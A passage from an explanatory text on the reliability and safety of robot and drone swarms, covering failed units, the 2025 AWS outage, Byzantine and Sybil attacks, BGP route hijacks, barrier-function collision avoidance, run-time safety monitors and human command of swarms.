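With two anchored robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Even in those six, up to three healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with the broken ones.

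From these times Bjerknes and Winfield estimated what would happen in larger swarms. A larger swarm of this type is wider, in proportion to $\sqrt N$, and also slower, in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. On average it has to travel half its own width to leave a failed robot behind, so the time needed grows in proportion to $N$:

$$t_s = 87.9\,N \text{ seconds}.$$

A swarm of ten robots needs about 15 minutes to get clear of a failed robot, and a swarm of 40 needs almost an hour. Robots in an earlier field survey ran for eight hours on average before failing. At that rate, each of the 40 has about an 11% chance of failing in that time. The model counts a swarm as working if at least 90% of its robots work, so a swarm of ten has about a 97% chance of still working, but a swarm of 40 has only a 50% chance.

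Bjerknes and Winfield never tested 40 robots, so the fall in reliability is a prediction. It rests on the 90% limit, which came from trials with ten robots, and on treating every failure as the worst kind. The result also applies only to robots that must stay together. Drones photographing separate fields would leave a broken one behind. But one counterexample is enough to show that swarms aren't robust by default, and the measured times make this one convincing.

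If each robot ran for 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm that stays 90% reliable in the model would grow from 20 robots to 70. A swarm could also detect broken robots and ignore or remove them, which Bjerknes and Winfield compare to an immune system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that abandoning broken robots frees the swarm but doesn't repair them, which matters in a long mission that needs a minimum number of working robots. Many robots wear out gradually, so a swarm could sometimes withdraw one for repair before it fails.

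A swarm's immune system can also attack healthy units. If robots expel any neighbour that seems slow, the swarm could lose several healthy members when mud slows them down.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Something similar happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, during an outage that began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to an error in the non-AI automation that kept a database service's addresses up to date.

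Programs find the database through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the network addresses of working machines. An AWS program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these lists to DNS. The three copies ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the loss of one would do no harm.

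The failure took five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started to clean up by deleting plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan to the database's main address, overwriting the newer plan. It had checked the plan's age only once, before the delay.
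5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and every address in it disappeared.

The database was now unreachable by name, and the missing plan left the records in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair. Engineers had to restore the records by hand, which took until 2:25 the next morning, more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

The three Enactors would have coped well with one of them crashing. A slow Enactor did more harm than a dead one, much as an anchored robot does, and all three had the same flaw. A single Enactor could not have conflicted with another copy, but if it had stopped, all updates would have stopped too. The system was not a pure swarm, because one Planner produced all the plans. Its failure still closely resembles the ARPANET's, since both began with a test of which message was newer. The ARPANET's rule ranked messages in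 a circle, whereas the result of Amazon's check was correct at first and then went out of date.

Most of the outage came after engineers repaired the database. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost regular contact with many of them. It then tried to renew contact with so many at once that attempts expired before they could finish, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. Engineers cleared the queue by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the system.

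New virtual servers then started faster than AWS could send out their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some before they were fully connected and took healthy machines out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks, which led to more automatic removals. Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and capacity returned.

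AWS afterwards disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had corrected the error. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove. A swarm that expels suspicious members needs a similar limit, because a mistaken test could otherwise remove most of the swarm within seconds.

### Byzantine units

Broken units often fall silent or send obvious nonsense. A Byzantine unit may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different neighbours. It may be hostile, or it may have a fault that looks like deceit. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped round a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors.

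A group of three units cannot always coordinate correctly if one is faulty or hostile. Suppose drone A leads and tells drones B and C which way to fly. B receives "north" from A, but C reports that A sent "south". Either C is misreporting A's message, or A sent B and C different directions. B cannot distinguish these cases, so no rule can give it the right answer every time.

With a fourth drone, D, each follower can relay the order it received to the other two and then follow the majority. If only D is hostile and A sends "north", B receives "north" from A and C and "south" from D, so it flies north. If only A is hostile and sends "north" to B and C but "south" to D, each follower ends up with two reports of "north" and one of "south", so all three fly north.

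Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least $3m+1$ units to cope with $m$ traitors when units can lie about what others told them. A group of 100 can therefore tolerate up to 33. If the units use unforgeable signatures, agreement is possible with any number of traitors, because C can no longer invent an order from A. A signature only proves who sent a message, so a faulty or hostile unit can still sign a false one.

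The kind of network matters too, because a router with a separate cable to each neighbour can send them different values more easily than a drone that broadcasts to everyone in range. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) calls a unit "malicious" if it follows its own rule but sends the same value to all its neighbours, and "Byzantine" if it can also send them different values.

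### Agreeing on a number

Swarms often need to agree on a measurement, such as a height or the wind speed. Suppose five drones report wind speeds of 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 50 metres per second, and the 50 is false. The mean is 18.04, far above the other four readings. Dropping the highest and lowest values leaves 10, 10.1 and 10.2, with a mean of 10.1.

If the hostile drone reports 0 instead, the filter drops the 0 and the 10.2, and the mean is 10.0. Whatever number it sends, even a plausible one, the result stays between 10.0 and 10.1. But the filter must drop at least as many values from each end as there are drones sending false values. If the drone that measured 10.2 also reports 50, dropping one value from each end leaves 10, 10.1 and 50, with a mean of 23.4.

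No drone in a large swarm receives every reading, so the units can repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' until they all hold nearly the same value. With plain averaging, one unit that never changes its own value can eventually pull the whole swarm to that value. A single drone could bring a flock down to any height by broadcasting that height and ignoring the others.

LeBlanc and colleagues prevent this with a filter that each unit applies on its own:

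1. Collect the neighbours' current values and sort them.
2. Discard the $F$ highest values that are above the unit's own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Do the same with the $F$ lowest values below its own.
4. Take a weighted average of the remaining values and its own.

$F$ is the assumed maximum number of hostile neighbours for any honest unit. If that limit holds, the honest units' values always stay within the range they started in. For example, if the honest drones start between 100 and 120 metres, hostile drones can't push any of them to 50. This is true for any network shape, but it doesn't guarantee that the units will agree.

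Whether drones reach agreement depends on which ones can hear each other. Suppose ten drones form two groups of five, and each drone can hear the other four in its group and exactly one in the other group. The first group starts at 100 metres and the second at 120. With $F = 1$, every drone discards the one value it hears that differs from its own. The groups therefore stay at 100 and 120 metres and never agree, although all ten drones are honest.

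By the usual measure this network is very well connected, since five drones would have to disappear before the rest could split into separate parts. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram generalise this example in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) and explain the stricter property that the filter needs. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of units, at least one group contains a unit with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. The ten-drone network is only 1-robust. The filter is certain to bring honest units to agreement if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust, because some unit will then always keep at least one value from outside its group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that $2F$-robustness isn't always enough against Byzantine neighbours.

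This filtering takes a lot of communication, because every unit needs at least $2F+1$ neighbours to tolerate $F$ hostile units. Tolerating three therefore takes at least seven neighbours per unit. Five drones that can all communicate with each other can tolerate one hostile drone. Drones searching along a valley might have only two neighbours each, and then the filter can discard everything a drone receives. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes this failure in groups with no uncooperative robots.

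Designers also can't easily check whether a large network is robust. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is $r$-robust is coNP-complete for any $r$ of 2 or more, so no known method is fast in every case. They also found that in large networks with random links, robustness almost always appears at the same density of links as ordinary connectivity. Networks like the two groups of five are unusual, but a drone swarm that splits up to pass round a hill could form one.

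The filter also works only if most units are right. If every drone has the same image-recognition program and it mistakes low sun for smoke, most drones will report a fire that doesn't exist, and the filter will discard any correct report. *Perception Uncertainty and Collective Robustness in AI-Driven Swarm UAV Systems*, a preprint, ranks the spread of such errors from drone to drone as the greatest risk during operation. The ranking comes from a formal method for weighing judgements about risk, so it is a reason to test the problem in flight rather than a measurement of it.

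### Forged identities

All these defences depend on counting units correctly. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and the filter relies on at most $F$ neighbours being hostile. An attacker who can invent names breaks both assumptions with a single machine. In the wind example, suppose the hostile drone reports 50 under three names. The seven readings are then 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2, 50, 50 and 50. Dropping one from each end leaves a mean of 26.06, which is worse than the plain average before the drone forged the extra names.

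In 2002 John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named this the Sybil attack. He argued that units that meet as strangers can't reliably prevent it without a trusted authority to vouch for each identity. When all the drones belong to one owner, the owner can act as that authority by giving each drone a secret key before take-off. The drones can then ignore any message without a valid signature. An attacker who captures one drone gains only one vote, unless all the drones share a key, in which case the attacker can pose as any of them.

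This is a central component, but the swarm doesn't need to contact it during the flight. It becomes more of a burden if drones join mid-flight, or if the owner needs to cancel a stolen drone's key while some others are out of range.

### False route announcements

The Internet's networks have no single owner that can vouch for them all. BGP, the protocol they use to exchange routes, originally had no way to check whether a network was entitled to the addresses it announced.

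In February 2008, the government of Pakistan ordered the country's networks to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a route to a block of 256 YouTube addresses, intending to send its own customers' requests to a dead end. Its international provider passed the route on to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing a larger block of 1,024 addresses that included these 256, and routers always prefer the route for the smaller block. Much of the world's YouTube traffic therefore went to Pakistan for about two hours. YouTube recovered some of it by announcing even smaller blocks, and the outage ended after the provider withdrew the false route.

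As on the ARPANET, most of the routers involved had no faults and followed their rules. The mistake spread because the provider didn't check its customer's announcement.

The main defence today is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce separately. Other networks download these records and can reject any route that contradicts them. With a record for YouTube's addresses, other networks could have seen that Pakistan Telecom's route came from the wrong network and covered too small a piece.

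Signed records first covered more than half of all routes to IPv4 addresses (the older type) in May 2024, according to a monitor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A record helps only where other networks check it. Most of the largest international carriers check them, which stops many false routes from travelling far, but a smaller network that doesn't check can still accept a false route from a neighbour.

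The check covers only the last network on a route, where the packets are supposed to arrive. An attacker can announce a path that ends with the rightful network and claim to be next to it. The forged path is one step longer, so fewer networks will choose it, but it still passes the check. BGPsec, a standard from 2017, prevents this by having every network on the path sign the announcement. Hardly any networks use it, partly because routers have to do far more computation, and partly because its protection ends at the first network that hasn't adopted it.

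A newer and simpler proposal, Autonomous System Provider Authorization, has each network sign a list of its providers. For example, the university that buys connections from providers P and Q might pass P's routes on to Q by mistake. It would then be offering to carry traffic between two much larger networks, which would probably overwhelm its links. The route would pass RPKI's basic check because the addresses and their owners would all be genuine. With signed lists, Q could see that P doesn't list the university as a provider and reject the route. Networks are only beginning to use this method.

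### Jamming and false positions

Jamming drowns out radio signals with stronger ones, so messages don't arrive. False positioning signals make a receiver calculate the wrong location. Either can affect every drone in an area at once, so both have the same effect in the reliability formula as the shared bug.

Drones are harder to jam if they change frequency often, use antennas that favour the direction of their neighbours, and need few messages. Losing satellite positioning affects a drone less if it can also navigate with its own sensors, as the drones in the bamboo forest did.

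Cryptography can help against false positions. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation data as an official service since July 2025, which lets a suitable receiver reject forged data. Signatures don't stop jamming, and they give only partial protection against an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals.

Drones in a swarm can also detect false satellite signals by measuring the distances between one another, which a lone drone cannot do. A false signal from one transmitter tends to give every nearby receiver the same position. If two drones measure 20 metres between them by radio, but their satellite receivers put them 1 metre apart, the mismatch shows that something is wrong. Comparing only the satellite positions could miss this, since they would all match. Filtering out extreme values would make things worse if only a few drones had correct positions, because the filter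 could discard those as outliers.

Once a drone detects a mismatch, it can slow down, keep its distance using its own sensors, and land if the problem lasts. If it waits too long to land, it may fly into a forbidden area or a hillside. But if every drone lands at the first doubtful reading, an attacker can ground the whole swarm with a brief burst of interference.

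## How can a swarm be shown to be safe?

Suppose a drone's policy is to climb whenever something comes too close ahead. A drone tested against a pole climbs over it and passes the test. But when two such drones meet head-on, both climb at the same rate and stay on a collision course. No test of a single drone would reveal the problem, because it arises only when both drones follow the policy.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that the international safety standards for service and industrial robots also deal with individual robots and don't cover dangers that emerge at the level of the swarm.

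"Safe" can also mean different things. An engineer may want to show that the drones never collide, that they finish their task, or that they harm nobody outside the swarm. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, keeping every drone on the ground prevents collisions but also prevents the swarm from finding lost walkers.

### Checking every state

If one unit can be in $s$ states, $n$ units can be in $s^n$ joint states. With ten states each, three drones have 1,000 joint states, ten drones have 10 billion, and 20 drones have $10^{20}$. Testing every joint state of the 20 drones would take a computer about three million years at a million states per second.

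Model checking covers every case in a model rather than a sample of them. An engineer describes each unit's possible states and the steps between them, then specifies a property to check, such as "no two drones are ever in the same place". A program works through every combination of states that the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it lists the steps that led there, so the engineer can see what to fix.

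The number of joint states limits model checking to small groups or simple models. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments with detailed models, very close to the robots' real control programs, in which model checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

If the units are identical, the program can track only how many are in each state. For 20 drones with ten states each, this leaves about 10 million combinations instead of $10^{20}$. Counts work well for questions such as how many drones are likely to be searching after an hour. They can't show that two drones stay apart unless the states include positions, and then each drone has far more than ten states.

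Another approach is to prove how the swarm will behave from what each unit does locally. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) does this for simple robots that form a pattern without communicating. It shows that they never collide or split up, and eventually form the pattern from any starting arrangement. The proof requires a robot to move only while its neighbours are still, which drones in a gusty wind can't guarantee.

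All these results are about models, and a real drone may not behave like its model. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) adds that the best way to check one robot may differ from the best way to check the whole swarm, and that it isn't clear how to connect the two. A proof about the swarm could therefore depend on a model of the individual robots that nobody has checked.

### Proving a property for any number of units

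An operator may not know in advance how many drones will fly, and checking a swarm of ten doesn't prove anything about a swarm of eleven. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties that hold for swarms of any size. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of checking that two agents can never be in a restricted area together, however many agents there are.

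No algorithm can answer every question of this kind, as Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. A line of $n$ units can run any program that needs at most $n$ pieces of memory if each unit stores one piece and exchanges messages with its neighbours. An algorithm that could always decide whether a line of some length ever reaches the state "finished" could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

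This argument applies only if the units can store a program's memory in order. Units that are identical, can't tell one another apart and interact only in chance pairs can't do this, and algorithms can check some properties of such swarms for every size. In other restricted systems, researchers can prove that no new kind of violation appears beyond a certain number of units, called a cutoff. If the cutoff is five, checking swarms of up to five units is enough to cover all sizes.

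The difficulty of a proof also depends on the property being checked, and proving that a task gets done can be harder than proving that nothing bad happens. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) considers robots that move between locations on a ring of any size. No algorithm can decide in general whether the robots will reach a goal. An algorithm can decide whether they avoid forbidden arrangements if they move in synchronised rounds. If each robot moves at its own pace, this is possible only for a restricted class of policies.

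Engineers can also look for the threshold at which a swarm stops satisfying a property. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes a method that finds this threshold even when the designers don't know how many units the swarm will have.

### A control barrier function for two drones

A designer can add a rule that keeps a swarm out of dangerous states instead of checking every state it could reach. A control barrier function is a number $h$ that is positive or zero while the system is safe and negative when it is not. The rule limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit gets stricter as $h$ approaches zero.

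Take two drones flying towards each other along a line. The gap between them is $d$ and the smallest acceptable gap is $D$, so

$$h = d - D.$$

The rule is that $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

Since $D$ is fixed, $h$ falls at the speed at which the gap closes. If $v$ is that closing speed, then $dh/dt = -v$, and the rule becomes

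$$v \le \alpha(d - D).$$

If two drones are 5 metres apart and must stay at least 2 metres apart, then with $\alpha = 1$ per second their closing speed can be at most 3 metres per second, or 1.5 metres per second for each drone.

The rule keeps the drones apart because the most $h$ can fall is an exponential decay, $h(t) = h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. If both drones always fly as fast as the rule allows, the gap shrinks like this:

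| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Highest closing speed allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 0.15 |

A larger $\alpha$ lets the drones approach faster but makes them brake later and harder.

The rule acts as a filter between the drone's policy and its motors. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second at the start, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it would reduce 2 metres per second to 1.5, the closest speed allowed. In three dimensions, the filter limits only the part of the motion that brings the drones closer, so they can still pass each other.

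The filter can work without information about the policy's goal. The Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers remotely run their own programs on shared robots, relies on this. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) explains that barrier functions adjust users' commands as little as possible while preventing collisions.

### Enforcing the rule locally

Each drone can apply half of the limit by itself. If neither drone approaches the other faster than $\alpha h/2$, the gap between them can't close faster than $\alpha h$. Each drone only needs to measure the gap, so they don't have to exchange plans or use a central controller.

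Sharing the limit equally doesn't suit robots that brake differently. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) tested one large robot that could accelerate or brake at 0.5 metres per second squared and three small ones that could do so at 2. The limit can be divided in proportion to those figures, which gives a small robot 80% and the large one 20% when they meet. In the test, the robots had to swap places across a rectangle. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four arrived without a collision.

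A robot may not know how hard its neighbour can brake. Wang and colleagues have the robot start with a low estimate and raise it only after seeing the neighbour accelerate harder than that. They prove that the robots stay safe as long as the estimate is never too high.

The proof also requires the neighbour to apply its own share. Suppose an intruder ignores the rule and flies towards a drone at 3 metres per second. When the gap is 3 metres, $h$ is 1 and the closing speed may be at most 1 metre per second, so the drone must back away at 2 metres per second. A slow drone, or one with a wall behind it, can't always do this. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Byzantine units.

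### What weakens the guarantee

The simple rule assumes that drones can change speed instantly. Two drones closing at speed $v$, which can brake at $a_1$ and $a_2$, need a distance of $v^2/2(a_1+a_2)$ to stop. They can stop in time only if

$$v \le \sqrt{2(a_1+a_2)(d-D)}.$$

If each can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the limit at a gap of 5 metres is 2.45 metres per second, below the 3 that the simple rule allows. At 3 metres per second they would need 4.5 metres to stop and end up half a metre apart. Wang and colleagues avoid this by including the braking distance in $h$, so that their filter limits acceleration instead of speed.

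When drones are approaching each other, delay makes the measured gap larger than the real one. If they close at 3 metres per second and their measurements are 0.2 seconds old, a measured gap of 5 metres is actually 4.4 metres, and the closing speed should be at most 2.4 metres per second. Two ideal drones that start from a standstill and always fly at the limit still keep the minimum gap if the delay is no more than $1/(e\alpha)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. That is 0.37 seconds for $\alpha = 1$, but only 0.07 seconds for $\alpha = 5$. Designers can allow for delay by increasing $D$, which keeps the drones further apart. They have to allow for position errors in the same way.

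Many tests avoid this problem because an overhead camera system supplies the robots' positions. Wang and colleagues used one. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also did, because its small drones couldn't carry the necessary sensors. Such tests show that the filter works with good measurements, but not that drones can obtain those measurements outdoors.

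In a crowd, the rules for different neighbours can conflict. Hovering would satisfy every rule if drones could stop instantly, but they have momentum. A drone may need to brake to avoid a slow neighbour ahead but speed up to avoid a fast one behind. If no command satisfies both rules, the filter has no safe command to give. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) notes that limited braking, the geometry of the space and random disturbances can each cause it.

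The filter can also stop the swarm from working. If the two drones on the line are each heading for the other's starting point, they slow down and hover just over 2 metres apart, and neither arrives. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that such deadlocks occur at the edge of the safe region, where each robot's pull towards its goal exactly balances the push that keeps it away from its neighbours. It gives a decentralised method that provably gets the robots out of deadlock and to their goals. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) has each agent turn on its deadlock routine only when necessary, so that the routine doesn't slow it down at other times.

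### Learned barrier functions

Writing a barrier function by hand is easy for drones on a line but hard for real aircraft, which tilt to change direction and have limited thrust. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network to act as the barrier function and another to choose actions. The networks use information about each agent's neighbours and its distances to obstacles, and can handle any number of neighbours.

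Zhang and colleagues trained their method with eight agents and tested it in simulation with up to 1,024. It did up to 40% better than leading reinforcement learning methods in tests with 1,024 agents, and up to 20% better than the best hand-written barrier functions in tests with up to 256. Its success rate was over 95% in crowded two-dimensional spaces but only a little over 55% in complex settings with realistic aircraft dynamics. The researchers also flew small Crazyflie quadcopters, including a test in which eight of them swapped places.

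They prove that one barrier function of this kind can guarantee safety for a group of any size. But the proof applies only if the function meets the barrier condition everywhere, and training doesn't ensure that a neural network does. *A Temporal Barrier Framework* reports the same limit for its own learned function, which loses the formal guarantee because it can err in either direction. Training the function to err only on the cautious side would restore the guarantee, but the drones would then keep further apart than necessary. In long simulations without hostile drones, drones using the learned function collided about as often as those using an exact rule based on distance.

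*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes drones trained to avoid collisions without a safety filter in flight. A central filter for 20 drones must consider 190 pairs and takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available. The trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds on each drone.

Simply removing the filter after training doesn't work, because the filter corrects dangerous commands during training and the policy never learns that they are dangerous. A policy trained this way with a standard learning method collided in 98% of test runs once the filter was off. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained the policy only on the corrected commands. They also generated situations in which drones were about to collide, used the filter to compute a command for each, and trained the policy to copy those commands.

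They prove that small errors don't accumulate, at least for drones that can set their velocity directly. In the notation above, if the drones never exceed the permitted closing speed by more than $\nu$, the gap never falls below $D - \nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and an excess of at most 0.2 metres per second, the minimum gap shrinks from 2 metres to 1.8.

In 1,800 simulated runs with one or three drones, policies that used only local information had no collisions. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 600 runs, at 95% confidence. In the most crowded setting, with three drones and four obstacles, about 5% of the drones with the simpler dynamics and 7% of those with momentum didn't reach their goals. A policy trained with three drones also worked without collisions in groups of up to eight, and it ran in groups of 20. The real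 flights used at most five drones.

*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method to drones that carry a load together, using a learned barrier and transferring the policy from simulation to real drones. In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) treat a very large swarm as a density, like a gas, and set limits on that density. They tested this approach only in simulation. It suits rules such as "keep most of the swarm away from the town", but a safe average density doesn't by itself keep two particular drones apart.

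### Run-time assurance

A barrier filter is one form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller when a safety limit is near. The idea goes back at least to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. Engineers have to show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that its fallback, such as landing, is safe, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

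*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a search and rescue drone swarm designed to keep working after a fault. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware from A to E, with A requiring the most rigorous development. The design gives the safety monitor grade B, the flight controls grade C and the swarm logic grade D. The monitor runs on separate hardware, so a crash in the swarm software can't disable it.

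The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and enforces a fixed response to each fault. A motor fault limits the drone's speed, poor satellite positioning makes it land, and a lost link sends it home. The drone also broadcasts its ratings. When the swarm divides up work, a degraded drone's bid for a task that requires agility becomes infinitely high, which rules it out, but it can still win a job as a radio relay. In one scenario, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor restricts the drone within 100 milliseconds, and the other drones take over its search area within half a second.

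The numerical argument concerns the uncontrolled crash of one drone, which should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. The flight computer is assumed to fail $10^{-4}$ times per hour and the monitor $10^{-8}$ times. If the monitor catches a fraction $C$ of the computer's faults, the target requires

$$10^{-4}(1-C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7},$$

so $C$ must be above 0.9991. The monitor may miss at most nine dangerous faults in 10,000.

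This calculation leaves out the chance of a second fault while the drone flies home. Giacomossi and colleagues put that chance at up to $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ and describe it as below the target, although it is 170 times the target. Leaving it out is still reasonable, because it applies only after a first fault. If first faults occur $10^{-4}$ times per hour, a first fault followed by a second on the flight home occurs up to about $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour.

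The framework is a conceptual design with a theoretical argument. Giacomossi and colleagues have not built or flown it, and they estimated the half-second response by working through the scenario on paper. They say that engineers would have to inject faults into real hardware to learn whether the monitor catches enough of them. Flight tests alone could hardly show that the crash rate is below one in 10 million hours, because doing so with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a crash, or 34 years of non-stop flying by 100 drones.

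The argument is weakest for collisions within the swarm. The target is stricter, at one collision per billion flight hours, but the only support for meeting it is a diagram in which a collision requires both the shared planning and the drone's own avoidance system to fail. Both run on the same mission computer, so one fault could disable them together. The monitor would detect the failed planner and order a fallback, but the drone might not be able to detect its neighbours during the fallback.

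A fallback that is safe for one drone can also be dangerous for many. If jamming cuts every link, all the drones fly home at once and may collide, so the framework gives each one its own altitude for the return. The extra hardware requires drones heavier than about 10 kilograms, which rules out palm-sized ones like those in the bamboo forest.

Other designs put the last check closer to the motors. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes analogue circuits that limit or block unsafe motor commands without software, so an attacker who takes over the drone's computer can't switch them off remotely by changing code. Blocking a command is riskier for drones than for ground vehicles, because a drone without thrust falls. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026), the same researchers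 propose putting the swarm's timing and authorisation rules into programmable chips, but they have no complete prototype or measurements.

### Checklists and measurable requirements

Monitors and barrier functions enforce limits that somebody has already chosen. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions to help engineers find the dangers before setting those limits. Four cover whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone can analyse failures, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, with one question on each for individual robots and one for the swarm.

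Asking twice is useful because the answers can differ. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) give the example of small delivery robots that gather outside a hospital. Each robot may be light, slow and good at avoiding people, but together they could block the entrance. A checklist can reveal such a danger, but answering "no" to a question about harm doesn't prove the answer is right.

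AERoS turns such concerns into requirements that engineers can test. It is a six-stage process for assuring emergent behaviour, which covers the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the design, its verification and its deployment. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate it with robots that store and fetch coats at public events. Their example requirements include:

- less than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second when no robot has a fault
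- an increase of less than 0.1% in such collisions when 10% of the robots can't communicate
- less than 10% of the robots standing still outside the delivery area at any time
- a speed below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest

The limit on how long robots stand still would expose a deadlock that a collision test would miss. Different requirements need different evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulation or physical tests for robots with faulty wheels, whose motion is hard to model, and probabilistic model checking to assess how long robots stand still.

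The AERoS requirements were checked in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square, although the events could have up to 10,000 guests. The simulation left out the requirement that people carry devices which tell the robots where they are. This omission is serious because a robot can slow down near a guest only if it knows that the guest is there. AERoS also lacks a worked example of the whole process. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses the AERoS requirements and criticises earlier formal models of swarms because they did not use simulation data to make the models accurate.

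### What each method can show

The methods support different claims, so a designer will usually need several of them.

| Method | No collision within the swarm | Task completed | No harm to people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Proof, for the model | Proof, for the model | Only if the model includes people |
| Hand-written barrier function | Proof, if its assumptions hold | No, because of deadlock | Only for people the drones can detect and avoid |
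| Learned barrier function | Mostly test results | Test results | Little evidence so far |
| Giacomossi and colleagues' framework | Qualitative argument | Plan for sharing out lost work | Numerical argument about crashes |
| AERoS | Measurable limits and tests | Limits on stalled robots | Limits on speed and distance |
| Hunt and Hauert's checklist | Questions | No direct question | Questions |

People outside the swarm are the hardest to protect, because they don't follow its rules and may not appear in its models. A drone can obey every barrier rule and still distract a driver or drop a part on someone. A swarm can also do harm by failing at its task. Giacomossi and colleagues class a failure to find the search target as minor and allow up to one per 1,000 flight hours, but a lost walker could die if the swarm doesn't find them.

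A safety proof can still fail in use if the conditions it assumes are not met. Designers can turn those conditions into limits for each flight, such as the number of drones, the wind speed and the age of messages. A monitor on each drone can then check the wind speed and message age, and slow or land the drone if either exceeds its limit.

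## Who can command, stop and answer for a swarm?

Even if every drone carries a safety monitor, a human operator still has to set the swarm's task, change it when conditions change and end it if something goes wrong. People who say swarms are hard to control partly mean that this job is hard.

### Commanding one drone, a few leaders or the whole group

Commanding units one at a time gives an operator precise control but takes too long in a large swarm. If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention, a round of 100 drones takes nearly 17 minutes. Small drones' batteries often last 10 to 20 minutes, so many would need to land before the operator got back to them.

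An operator who steers a few leaders needs fewer commands than one who steers every unit, because the other units' own rules make them follow the leaders. One hostile unit can pull a flock off course in the same way. A swarm that filters out possible attackers could therefore filter out its leaders too, unless the leaders' messages carried a signature.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes a variation in which the operator controls one robot that herds the swarm as a dog herds sheep. Participants drove the helper directly in some trials and chose from ready-made movements in others. The ready-made movements gave better results and a lower workload. They were defined relative to the outline of the whole group, so they still worked when the group stretched or split. However, participants wanted to be able to take direct control when the swarm broke up.

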